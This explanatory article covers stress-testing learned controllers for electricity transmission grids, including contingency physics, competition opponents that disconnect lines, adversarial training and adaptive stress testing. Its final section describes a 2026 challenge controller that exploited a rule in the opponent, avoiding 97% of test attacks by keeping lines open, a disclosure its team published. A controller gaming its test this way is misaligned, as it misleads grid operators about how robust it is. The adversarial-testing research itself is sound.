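# Generating rare and extreme contingencies to stress-test learned grid controllers

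## Grid contingencies, learned controllers and the parts of a stress test

An electricity transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to the towns and factories that use it. Its lines, transformers and generators sometimes fail without warning, and engineers call the unplanned loss of one or more of them a contingency. A learned grid controller is software that chooses a remedy, such as opening a switch or reducing a power station's output, using a policy learned from data or in simulation. The worst contingencies are so rare that they hardly appear in the historical record, so testers have to construct them. RAND, an American research institute, warns that AI could act erratically in such emergencies because training data represent them poorly.

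### How power divides, and why a lost line loads the others

Nobody can send power down a chosen line. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), physics sets the flows, and when a line disconnects its power redistributes itself over the lines that remain. Suppose three parallel lines join a generating region to a city that draws P megawatts (MW). The power splits in inverse proportion to each line's reactance x, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current:

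$$f_i = P \cdot \frac{1/x_i}{\sum_j 1/x_j}$$

With P at 300 MW, three identical lines carry 100 MW each. If one fails and the city's demand stays at 300 MW, the other two carry 150 MW each. The split is uneven when the reactances differ. With reactances of 1, 1 and 2, the lines carry 120, 120 and 60 MW, and losing one of the first two puts 200 MW on the other and only 100 MW on the third, regardless of how much spare capacity the third has. In a real grid with hundreds of lines, the lost flow spreads over every path between the two ends of the failed line, with most of it usually taking nearby paths.

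Every line has a thermal limit, because current heats the metal and stretches it, and an overloaded line can sag towards the ground or be damaged. Automatic protection or an operator will usually disconnect a badly overloaded line before that happens, which shifts its flow onto other lines. If those lines then overload and are disconnected in turn, the result is called a cascade.

Operators must also keep voltage within a set band at every point of the grid. Loaded lines absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work, and a shortage of it lowers the voltage. The amount each line absorbs grows with the square of its current, so supplying the city through two lines at 150 MW instead of three at 100 MW raises the total absorbed by about half. If nothing else brings flows and voltages back within limits, the last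 resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers on purpose to keep the rest supplied.

Operators plan for this with the N-1 standard, under which the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. N-k means the grid with k components lost, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with k. The 118-substation test grid that researchers often use has 186 lines, so it has 186 possible single-line outages, 17,205 pairs and 1,055,240 triples.

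Testers compute the consequences with one of three kinds of model. The first, the DC approximation, is a set of linear equations for active power alone. It assumes that voltages stay near their normal values, so it cannot reveal a voltage problem. The second, AC power flow, solves the full nonlinear equations for a steady state, including voltages and reactive power. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's system operator, NESO, reports that AC power flow takes 18 times as long as DC on a network of British size. DC results typically fall within 1–2% of AC, but errors can reach about 25%, and the review warns of systematic misestimates when the grid is under stress, which is the condition a stress test examines.

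Dynamic simulation follows the seconds after a disturbance, as generators speed up or slow down and protection systems act. It can show whether the grid reaches a new steady state, which neither steady-state method can. Engineers used it to study the Chilean blackout of February 2025, according to de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, a digest of papers for the engineering association CIGRE. They add that capturing the fast electronics of modern wind, solar and battery plants may require a finer kind of model than the usual dynamic ones, one that traces the electrical waveform itself.

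### What learned controllers do

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. Researchers have applied this method to several tasks.

In topology switching, the controller changes the grid's connections by opening or closing a line, or by splitting a substation's equipment into two separate groups. This redirects power flows at almost no cost. The common alternative, redispatch, turns one generator down and another up, and it is expensive. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts German congestion costs at about €2.774 billion for 2024. Switching is hard because there are so many possible configurations. For the 118-substation grid, *Power Grid Congestion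 Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives a theoretical upper bound of 2^532, which is too many to search exhaustively, so a trained policy that proposes a few good candidates looks attractive.

Voltage control adjusts generators, capacitors and transformer settings to keep voltages within their allowed range. Emergency load shedding means deciding within moments which customers to cut off and how many. The best-known learned controller for this task is probably HADREC, a deep reinforcement learning system for real-time emergency control from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

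Much of the research on topology and redispatch uses the simulator Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE built and released as open source for its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. At each five-minute step, the controller receives the state of the grid and returns an action, and Grid2Op computes the new flows. By default, the controller may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step, and then must wait before changing the same equipment again. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically. The run ends when any customer load or generator loses its connection.

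Two of Grid2Op's conventions limit what a good score means. The simulator handles voltage control and the balance of supply and demand itself, so the score is little evidence of how well a controller would manage either. The basic rules also contain no unexpected outages, as van der Sar and colleagues point out. To approach the N-1 standard of real operations, a tester has to add an opponent, a program that disconnects lines during the run.

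Learned controllers have become very good at running small grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a controller that plans by simulating sequences of actions, as the chess program AlphaZero does. On a 14-substation grid, it kept the power on for an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps (98.43% of four weeks), compared with 847 steps when the controller did nothing. They call the benchmark effectively solved, but note that real networks have thousands of nodes.

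Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) ran standard learning algorithms on several Grid2Op grids for *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they designed with grid operators. The best survived 99% of a month on the grid with 14 substations, but none survived more than 29% on the grids with 36 and 118 substations. Most of the larger grids also included random line outages, which the small one did not. The algorithms were off-the-shelf and limited to 48 hours of computing, so the 29% figure is a poor guide to what a specialised team could achieve.

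### How far they have come towards control rooms

PJM runs the grid across all or part of thirteen American states. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists uses for AI such as forecasting, outage planning and operator training, and writes, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes tools that give operators in Texas insights and recommendations.

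Topology tools are further along, though most use little machine learning. NESO counted partly developed tools in operation at 13 transmission operators, with a handful in the early stages of implementing machine learning, and found none that an operator had fully embedded in its systems. One of the best known is GridOptions, from the Dutch operator TenneT, but sources disagree about whether it is AI-based. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts it among the first AI-based tools in control rooms, while *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a tool that screens switching options by fast load-flow calculation, covers eight substations and runs a day ahead. The second description is more specific, and if it is right, GridOptions is not a learned controller. TenneT may have adopted machine learning since then. LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy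 arm, lists machine-learning-driven topology optimisation among TenneT's measures against congestion.

The clearest case of learned control with operating results is a voltage controller in Japan's Nagano region. According to a digest by de Oliveira and colleagues, its neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) are trained offline and then recommend settings online. In operation, the controller kept voltages within their target ranges with noticeably less switching of equipment. The digest also covers interviews in which European operators said that promising academic topology tools fail in practice because they ignore N-1 security, voltage limits, coordination with neighbouring grids, or whether staff can carry out the switching.

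Even in ordinary conditions, results from simulation do not reliably carry over to real systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one at an industrial site. The learned controller was cheaper over 90 simulated days, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In a three-day real trial, it cost slightly more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and did much worse on security of supply. The trial was very short, and a factory's energy plant is very different from a transmission grid, but the cost advantage disappeared even though the developers had calibrated their simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists achieving robust performance under rare but critical contingencies among the obstacles to deployment. A real trial under such contingencies is hardly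 possible.

### The five parts of a stress test

A scenario is one complete test case. It starts from an operating point, which is the demand, generation, topology and voltages just before anything goes wrong. The tester then chooses the initiating outages and a propagation rule, which determines how the grid reacts to them and which other components drop out. The controller response covers what the software chooses to do and what the test allows it to do, and how fast. Finally, the failure criterion determines whether the outcome is a pass or a fail.

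The three identical lines from the earlier example now have a limit of 120 MW each, and the city draws 300 MW. When one line fails, the flow on each of the other two jumps to 150 MW, or 125% of its limit. Any line that spends more than ten minutes above its limit disconnects, which is close to the usual Grid2Op rule. The controller can start a gas plant inside the city whose output rises by 8 MW a minute. Bringing the two lines back to 120 MW each takes 60 MW from the plant, which it reaches in seven and a half minutes. Nobody loses supply, so the controller passes if the criterion is "no load lost".

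Now change one part at a time and leave the rest alone.

| Part of the test | The change | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point | The city draws 360 MW | The lines need 120 MW of relief, which takes 15 minutes; both disconnect after ten | Fail |
| Initiating outages | Two lines fail together | The last line carries 300 MW and needs 180 MW of relief, which takes over 22 minutes | Fail |
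| Propagation | Lines disconnect after five minutes | The plant has supplied only 40 MW, each line still carries 130 MW, and both drop out | Fail |
| Controller response | An operator takes three minutes to approve the action | Relief arrives after ten and a half minutes, half a minute late | Fail |
| Failure criterion | "No line above its limit at any time" | Exactly what happened before | Fail |

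The policy is the same in every row. A tester who wanted it to pass could arrange that just as easily. If the city draws 240 MW, losing one line leaves the other two exactly at their limits, so even a controller that does nothing passes. A study that computes the flows once after the outage and once after the remedy, without accounting for the time between them, would also accept a remedy that relies on a gas plant that takes an hour to start.

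The delay for approval matters because nearly every tool now near a control room only makes recommendations. A test that lets the software act at once measures a faster system than the one the operator would have. The rule for disconnection is also contestable. Marchesini and colleagues concede that Grid2Op's automatic disconnections do not fully capture real practice, where operators try to prevent overheating at all costs. A pass rate therefore means little unless the tester specifies all five parts.

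### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Someone may run thousands of scenarios to find out whether any of them makes the controller fail, or to estimate how often it would fail in service. People often confuse these two goals, and a method that achieves one can be useless for the other.

To estimate a failure probability, the tester needs a nominal distribution, meaning the probabilities assigned to scenarios before any tilt towards severe ones. The simplest procedure, crude Monte Carlo, draws scenarios at random from that distribution, runs the controller on each, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Suppose each of the three lines has a one in a thousand chance of being out in any given hour, independently of the others, and the controller can handle the loss of one line but not two. Two or more lines are out in about three hours per million. A test of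 10,000 random draws has roughly a 3% chance of including even one such hour, so the tester will almost certainly see no failures, even though the controller fails whenever two lines are out.

A search easily finds the weakness, because there are only three pairs of lines and the first one the tester tries exposes it. For the N-1 case, Marchesini and colleagues argue that environments should replace random opponents with exhaustive testing of single failures or with adversaries tailored to the controller under test. Exhaustive testing takes much more computation on larger grids, because each outage can happen at any time step. On the 118-substation grid, 186 lines and 8,064 time steps make about 1.5 million single-line cases for one four-week series, not counting pairs. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, puts the number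 of plausible scenarios for a real grid in the billions and says that operators analyse only a few. This explains the interest in opponents and other searches that target harmful contingencies directly.

A search for failures cannot estimate how often they will occur. All three pairs failed, but the tester picked them for their severity, so that result doesn't give a failure rate. The three-in-a-million figure came entirely from the assumed outage rate and the assumption of independence. If storms took out two of the lines together in one hour out of every ten thousand, the probability of failure would be more than thirty times higher, but the search would return the same result. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret unless it was exhaustive, because the search may have been weak or the controller strong.

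Some methods, such as importance sampling, favour severe scenarios and then correct for that bias, which estimates a probability with far less computation. The estimate still carries any errors in the nominal distribution, and a finite number of runs adds its own uncertainty. These limits matter little to a developer looking for a weakness to repair, for whom one reproducible failure is more useful than a million passes. An operator deciding whether to let the software act without approval needs the probability and some reason to believe the distribution behind it.

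## Opponents that disconnect lines in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

In 2020, RTE added an opponent to one track of its Learning to Run a Power Network competition because Grid2Op's basic rules contain no unexpected outages. This robustness track, which ran alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used a synthetic grid of 36 substations and 59 lines, roughly a third of the 118-substation test grid. Its opponent followed a fixed rule with some randomness. Other researchers soon used reinforcement learning to train opponents that did far more damage than the competition's opponent to at least one of the winning controllers.

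### The 2020 opponent's rules

The opponent disconnected one line at a time for four hours, and the controller could not reconnect it in the meantime. It attacked at most once in each 24-hour period, at a random moment. Three RTE researchers, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, explain that they exposed only ten lines to attack so that the competition would not be too hard. All ten also went out for scheduled maintenance, so controllers had some practice at running without them. The probability of attacking line i at time t was

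$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\rho_{i,t}/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_{j,t}/\alpha_j}$$

where ρ is the line's current as a fraction of its thermal limit and α is the average of that fraction over time.

Suppose one line usually runs at 80% of its limit and now runs at 88%, while another usually runs at 40% and now runs at 60%. Their ratios of current to usual loading are 1.1 and 1.5, so the opponent is more likely to attack the second line, even though the first is closer to its limit. If the opponent used raw loading instead, it would aim most of its attacks at the first line every day.

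The designers accepted this compromise because they wanted two things that conflict. Attacks had to be dangerous, which favours heavily loaded lines, and they also had to fall fairly evenly across the ten lines, because that is closer to reality and harder for contestants to predict. Omnes and colleagues describe the ideal opponent as one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t + \mu \max_{i,j} |n_i - n_j|\right]$$

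Here R is the controller's reward, n is the number of attacks on a line, and μ sets the opponent's penalty for spreading attacks unevenly across lines. They approximated that ideal with the handwritten weighted rule because training an opponent would have required reliable and varied controllers to train it against.

### What the scores showed

Omnes and colleagues ran four leading controllers and two baselines in both the robustness track and an earlier competition held with the WCCI conference. The only major difference was that the earlier competition had no opponent. On the competition's scale, doing nothing scores 0, completing a scenario scores 80, and keeping costs low can raise the score to 100.

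| Controller | Competition it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| reco_powerline | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |
| do_nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

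The controller from the track without an opponent lost two thirds of its score when the attacks began, while rl_agnet lost about a seventh. That suggests that training against an opponent helps, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they could not fully conclude this because they had only one strong controller from the WCCI competition. Different teams also built the four controllers in different ways, and the NeurIPS entrants had trained against the same kind of opponent they were tested against. The controller lujixiang had the best score without an opponent but came third with one, so a tester who skipped the attacks would have picked a controller that two others outperformed under attack.

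The opponent also tried very few of the possible outages. It could attack at most 168 times across the 24 week-long test scenarios. With ten lines and 2,016 time steps a week, those scenarios had 483,840 possible single-line outages.

### The weighted N-1 reward

To cover the rest, Omnes and colleagues devised a second measure. At every time step, they simulated the loss of each attackable line in turn and recorded S = 1 if no other line overloaded and S = 0 if one did. They then sorted the results from worst to best and added them up with steeply falling weights:

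$$R_t^{\text{eval}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j S_{(j),t}, \qquad w_j = \exp\left(-\lambda \frac{j-1}{n-1}\right)$$

They set λ so that the worst 20% of outages carry 95% of the weight. With ten lines, one dangerous outage then removes about 78% of the maximum reward, and two remove 95%. A plain average would fall by only 10% and 20%, which hides a serious weakness. A pure worst-case measure would drop to zero at the first dangerous outage, so it could not distinguish a grid with one weak point from a grid with ten.

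On this measure, rl_agnet was again clearly the best. For each of the ten lines, its grid was less likely to overload after an outage than the grid under the reco_powerline baseline. But binbinchen and lujixiang did hardly better than that baseline, although both had scored at least four times as much with the opponent present. Omnes and colleagues think this is because the N-1 reward measures only preparation. The simulation checks for overloads before the controller can respond, so a controller that lets the grid become vulnerable and then repairs it quickly gets a poor N-1 reward and a good competition score. N-1 practice often requires the grid to be secure before an outage happens, and survival under attack is not a reliable test of that. In several scenarios with heavy demand, none of the controllers stayed secure for long.

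### Training an adversary against a particular controller

A fixed rule does not adapt to the controller it is attacking. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an opponent to exploit a particular controller. They froze the controller's policy and treated it as part of the environment, which makes the opponent's task an ordinary Markov decision process, a problem in which each action changes the state and earns a reward. The opponent receives the state of the grid, chooses a line to disconnect, and earns the negative of the controller's reward, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards the disconnections that reduce the controller's reward most.

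Pan and colleagues limited the adversary to one attack every 50 steps, or about four hours, and to roughly a sixth of the lines. They also excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. They attacked the KAIST controller, which won the WCCI competition, and the PARL controller, which won at NeurIPS. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, over ten test scenarios and three trials. A scenario lasts at most 864 steps, or three days.

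| Attack | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, weighted by power flow | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Random attacks cut KAIST's survival on the larger grid from 738 steps to 55, compared with 35 under the learned adversary. But the learned adversary did much more damage to PARL than random attacks did, and in most runs it caused a blackout with a single attack. Someone who tested PARL only with random outages would have greatly underestimated the damage one well-chosen outage could do.

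These random attacks were also much harsher than the 2020 opponent's, coming up to nearly six times a day instead of once, so the figures are consistent with the respectable competition scores. The study's standard errors are small, but they measure variation between trials on the same ten scenarios. Ten other three-day stretches of demand and weather could give quite different averages.

Pan and colleagues call these white-box attacks, because the adversary trains against the controller it will attack. In a transfer attack, the adversary trains against one controller and then attacks another. An adversary trained on KAIST cut the survival of NANYANG, the third-placed WCCI controller, from 451 steps to 98, while an adversary trained on NANYANG itself cut it only to 186. The KAIST-trained adversary had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid, not just the quirks of one policy. But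 an adversary trained on a weak baseline controller barely affected NANYANG, which still survived 409 steps. A controller can therefore look robust simply because its tester trained a poor adversary. KAIST comfortably outlasted NANYANG without attacks but did worse than NANYANG under the strongest transfer attack.

### Training the controller against its adversary

The same adversary can supply training scenarios. In principle, controller and adversary should train together until neither can improve, but Pan and colleagues cite evidence that alternating between them is slow and doesn't reliably help. They used a simpler procedure, training KAIST for 100 passes without attacks and then for another 100 against a fixed adversary. The next table gives the steps survived on the 36-substation grid.

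| KAIST trained against | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training on random outages gave some protection against random outages but none against the learned adversary. Training on the learned adversary helped in every test condition, including normal operation without attacks, where the controller completed all ten scenarios.

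The controller is still far from safe, since surviving 333 steps means a blackout after about 28 hours. Pan and colleagues also left repeated rounds of training between controller and adversary to future work, so the controller survived those 333 steps against the adversary it had trained on. A new adversary trained against the hardened controller would be a harder test, because it might find a new weakness.

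### Rewarding failures that are also likely

Pan's adversary gets no extra reward for choosing a common outage over a rare one. Adaptive stress testing, which comes from aviation, adds a reward for choosing more likely disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that in many fields a sufficiently hostile environment can almost always force a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into any driver's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

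The method needs a nominal distribution p over the disturbances x. In a simplified form of the reward that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out, the adversary receives at each step

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time has run out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

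Here s is the current state, d is how far the system was from failure, and α is a very large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total over a run that ends in failure is the log-probability of the whole sequence. Because α is so large, any run that ends in failure scores higher than one that doesn't, and the most likely failure scores highest. The optional term in d helps guide the adversary early in training, before it has caused any failures.

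Suppose a controller fails if two particular lines both go out, each independently with a probability of one in a thousand, or if one sturdier line goes out, with a probability of one in ten thousand. The adversary earns log(10⁻⁶), or about −13.8, for the first failure and log(10⁻⁴), or about −9.2, for the second, so it settles on the sturdier line. An adversary with Pan's reward would choose whichever blackout reduced the controller's reward more.

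Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They searched for likely near-collisions among two or three planes and gave the results to the system's developers. They also built a differential version, which searches for cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. This version would suit grid controllers well, because losing some lines blacks out the grid no matter what the controller does. Pan and colleagues deleted those lines by hand, but a tester could instead search for outages that the operator's existing procedure handles and the learned controller does not.

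Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everything in the scenario and can get stuck on a local optimum. They also argue that the probability of the most likely failure bounds the others, since no other failure can be more likely. This limits the probability of each individual sequence, but not the total probability of failure. For example, suppose each of 186 lines is independently out for one hour in a thousand, and a controller fails whenever two or more are out. Any particular pair is out together for about one hour in a million, but the controller fails in about 1.5% of hours.

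Lipkis and Agogino of NASA make a similar criticism in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023). They argue that the failures adaptive stress testing finds tend to be minor variations on one another, and that their probability densities are easy to misread as evidence of very low risk. To address this, they run many more simulations around the failures the adversary has found and correct the count with importance weights. On a toy aircraft landing problem with a known failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, they estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. They warn that a partly trained adversary consistently underestimates the failure probability, which makes a system look safer than it is.

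### Whether adversaries find only implausible scenarios

An unconstrained adversary may produce disasters that never happen in practice. In slides on the same research, Lipkis and Agogino report that a trained adversary made a collision-avoidance system for small drones fail in 97% of attempts. That figure does not measure how often the system fails in service.

For single-line outages, the objection that these attacks are unrealistic is much weaker than it sounds. Pan's adversary usually needed to disconnect only one line to black out the grid PARL controlled, and the N-1 standard requires a grid to survive the loss of any one line. The attacks are unrealistically frequent, but that doesn't affect a blackout that follows the first one. Their timing is more questionable, because an adversary can wait for the hour when demand is highest, but lines do fail in such hours.

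The objection gets stronger as more lines are disconnected at once. In the 118-substation benchmark that *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes, the opponent can disconnect up to three lines at once, with at most one in each of three areas. If each line is out independently for one hour in a thousand, three particular lines are all out for about one hour in a billion. A storm could make a triple outage far more likely, but it would tend to hit lines close together, which the one-per-area rule forbids. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) goes further, combining multiple initial failures, an opponent and 25% more load in an environment it calls intentionally hostile. Survival under these conditions is encouraging, but failure is hard to interpret without some idea of how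 likely the combination is. Failures found by optimisation methods that search for the worst possible set of outages are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Adding a likelihood term helps only if the tester's probabilities are right. If the model treats outages as independent, adaptive stress testing will be biased against the multiple failures that storms cause. Pan's reward is better suited to sabotage, because an intelligent attacker picks the most harmful line regardless of how rarely it fails by itself.

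### Corrupted measurements and more frequent outages

In the more recent *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) corrupt the measurements that the controller receives, without changing the grid itself. They were responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no method for measuring robustness. They define robustness as maintaining performance under disturbance, and resilience as recovering after performance has dropped.

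Their robustness metrics include the loss of reward, the number of steps survived, how often the controller changes its action, and how similar the new action is to the original one. For resilience, they measure how long performance declines, how long it takes to recover, and the area between the reward curves with and without disturbance. They tested a controller on the 14-substation grid over 35 runs, with three sources of error. Random faults, such as a missing reading, and small calculated errors of up to 10% mostly left the reward and survival time above 90% of normal. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning pushed both below 30%. It could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, so its greater effect may come as much from larger errors as from better timing.

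The resilience metrics look less useful so far. The trained attacker was by far the most destructive disturbance, yet the controller's periods of decline were shorter and less frequent under it than under any other. With random faults, the area between the curves was 47, 146 and 55 when the probability of a new fault at each step was 20%, 40% and 60%, although a measure of harm should rise with the amount of disturbance. Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for a pass, and these results suggest that it would be premature to set them for resilience.

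The other extension is to disconnect lines more often. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, compared controllers trained only to limit line loading with others trained also to switch rarely and stay close to the normal topology. When a random opponent removed lines up to twice a day, the controllers trained on all three goals survived for 97.7% of a week on average, compared with 58.6% for those trained only on line loading. When it removed lines up to four times a day, the averages were 90.3% and 66.5%.

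The gap is large, and the idea behind it is plausible, because a grid near its normal, fully connected layout has more alternative paths when a line fails. But the narrow controllers did better with four outages a day than with two, and the broader ones did better with two than with none. More outages should not improve any controller's results, so chance probably explains much of these figures. The grid had only five substations, and there were only two test scenarios. Lautenbacher and colleagues also picked the longest-surviving policy from each set of broader controllers, an advantage that a single narrow policy did not have.

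### Testing every controller against every adversary

A single adversary provides only a limited test of a controller. A wind-farm study from the Technical University of Denmark has a better design, although it concerns false sensor readings rather than line outages. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that turn one turbine slightly out of the wind to keep its wake off the next, and adversaries that falsify wind and power readings within set limits. They trained the two sides in three ways: an arms race in which each new controller faced only the latest adversary, a method in which it faced a growing collection of all earlier adversaries, and a method in which both sides learned at the same time.

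The best controller from each method then faced the best adversaries from all the methods. Even in its worst pairing, the arms-race controller produced 7.9% more power than ordinary operation. A controller trained on conventional random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst pairing, though its results under ordinary noise had given little indication of this.

Testing across generations of the arms race also revealed forgetting. One controller could no longer work with clean readings, and another could no longer cope with ordinary noise. Some later adversaries were weaker than the first against a conventional controller that none of them had trained on. This cross-testing is worth copying, because testing only the latest pair would have missed all of these problems. The study covers just two turbines in a narrow range of winds, and Quick and colleagues say that repeating the training with different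 random seeds would almost certainly change the results, so the ranking of the three methods is not yet reliable.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), which describes a controller for the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, similarly proposes training grid controllers against several adversaries. Variety matters more when an opponent follows fixed rules, because a controller can score well by exploiting those rules. The paper's controller did this by opening lines in advance so that the benchmark cancelled the attacks.

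## A controller that avoided its test outages in the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge

In the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, the opponent cancelled any attack on a region where one of the lines it could target was already out of service. A team at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam built a controller that used this rule to avoid attacks, keeping one such line disconnected in each region. Over 764 practice runs, the opponent carried out 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the team turned this tactic off. The team disclosed the tactic in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* and published its code and run records.

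### The attack timetable and the cancellation rule

The research project behind the challenge planned three for 2026, on power grids, railways and air traffic, according to AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*. The power-grid challenge used a version of the 118-bus grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each run covered one week in five-minute steps.

The opponent could attack 22 lines, in three regions of six, ten and six. Each region had its own timetable of attacks, which the software drew at random at the start of the run and hid from the controller. An attack lasted two hours on average, and the average gap before the next one was 30 hours. That makes about five attacks per region in a week, or about 16 in total. When an attack fell due, the opponent ranked the region's n attackable lines by loading, from k = 0 for the least loaded to k = n − 1 for the most loaded, and chose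 among them with probability

$$p_k \propto 4^{k/(n-1)}$$

The most loaded line was therefore four times as likely to be targeted as the least loaded one. In a region with six attackable lines, their chances were about 30% and 7.5%.

If any attackable line in the region was out of service, for whatever reason, the opponent cancelled its attack there. The countdown to the next attack then failed to restart, so the opponent treated that attack as due five minutes later and cancelled it too if the line was still out. With about five attacks on the timetable, a line that stayed out for half an hour after the first cancellation could clear the region's attacks for the rest of the week.

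The public version of this opponent, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Opponent.geometricOpponent*, cancels an attack only when all the attackable lines are out. Otherwise, it picks one of those still in service. The challenge probably ran a modified version, because opening one line per region could hardly have prevented so many attacks under the public rule.

### How the controller used the rule

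The Amsterdam controller is not learned. At each step, it assembles candidate actions from a library of 907 substation layouts, from optimisation programs that adjust generators, storage and renewable output, and from a few simpler rules. It simulates candidates ten minutes ahead with AC power flow and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, counting overloads much more heavily than wasted renewable energy or redispatch. These simulations leave out unannounced outages, so they give the controller no reason to open a line to prevent an attack. The team added a separate rule for that:

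1. Before the runs, the team chose one attackable line in each region. It picked the line whose loss put the least strain on the rest of the grid, leaving out lines whose loss would split the network or make another attackable line the only link between two parts of it.
2. During a run, the controller opens any chosen line that is still in service, provided that no line on the grid is above 95% of its limit. The challenge allows one line operation per region per step, so all three lines can go out at once.
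3. As long as no line is above its limit, the controller does not reconnect a line that is the only attackable one out in its region. This includes lines that the opponent has disconnected.
4. When an attack falls due, the opponent finds a line out and cancels.

The controller doesn't simulate the effect of opening a line first, and the team acknowledges that it may open one when doing so is unsafe. On a real grid, opening one line wouldn't stop a tree from falling on another, and the grid would have three fewer lines to share the flow when that happened.

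### What the paired runs measured

The team ran several versions of the controller on the same 764 scenarios with the same random seeds. Every version therefore faced the same timetables, but its own actions determined how many of the attacks took place.

| Controller | Runs completed, of 764 | Attacks carried out | Attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 | 0.08 |
| Without opening the chosen lines | 679 | 2,378 | 3.1 |
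| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 | 1.6 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 | 4.6 |

Opening the lines prevented 97% of the attacks but raised the number of completed scenarios by only 27. The full controller completed 60 scenarios that the version without line-opening failed, and failed 33 that the other version completed. Some of those 33 failures probably happened because the grid was running with lines missing. Even so, of the nine components the team switched off one at a time, only an existing optimiser for generation and storage made a bigger difference to completions.

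Since 62 attacks can affect at most 62 runs, at least 702 of the 764 runs contained no attack. The full controller's 92% completion rate therefore mostly measures how it handles changing demand, changing weather and planned maintenance. The team says of the attack counts, "These numbers measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack."

The 2,378 attacks are still far fewer than the roughly 12,000 on the timetables, probably because the team switched off only the rule for opening lines and kept the rule against reconnecting them. After the first attack on a region, the line that the opponent had disconnected could stay out and prevent further attacks there. The average of 3.1 attacks per run, about one per region, fits this explanation. The 679 completions are thus decent evidence that the controller can usually survive about one unannounced outage per region per week.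 The team didn't report a run with both rules switched off, so these results don't show how the controller would cope with the full timetable.

The two simplest controllers were affected in the same way. The do-nothing controller never reconnected a line, so each region could be attacked at most once. The reconnect-only controller exposed a region to another attack whenever it reconnected a line there. It faced nearly three times as many attacks and completed 60 fewer runs. Reconnecting a line once it is available again is a basic part of grid operation, and in the 2020 competition the baseline that did so scored higher than doing nothing. The team didn't isolate the cause of the reversal, but the extra attacks are the most likely one.

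### The official results and the learned components

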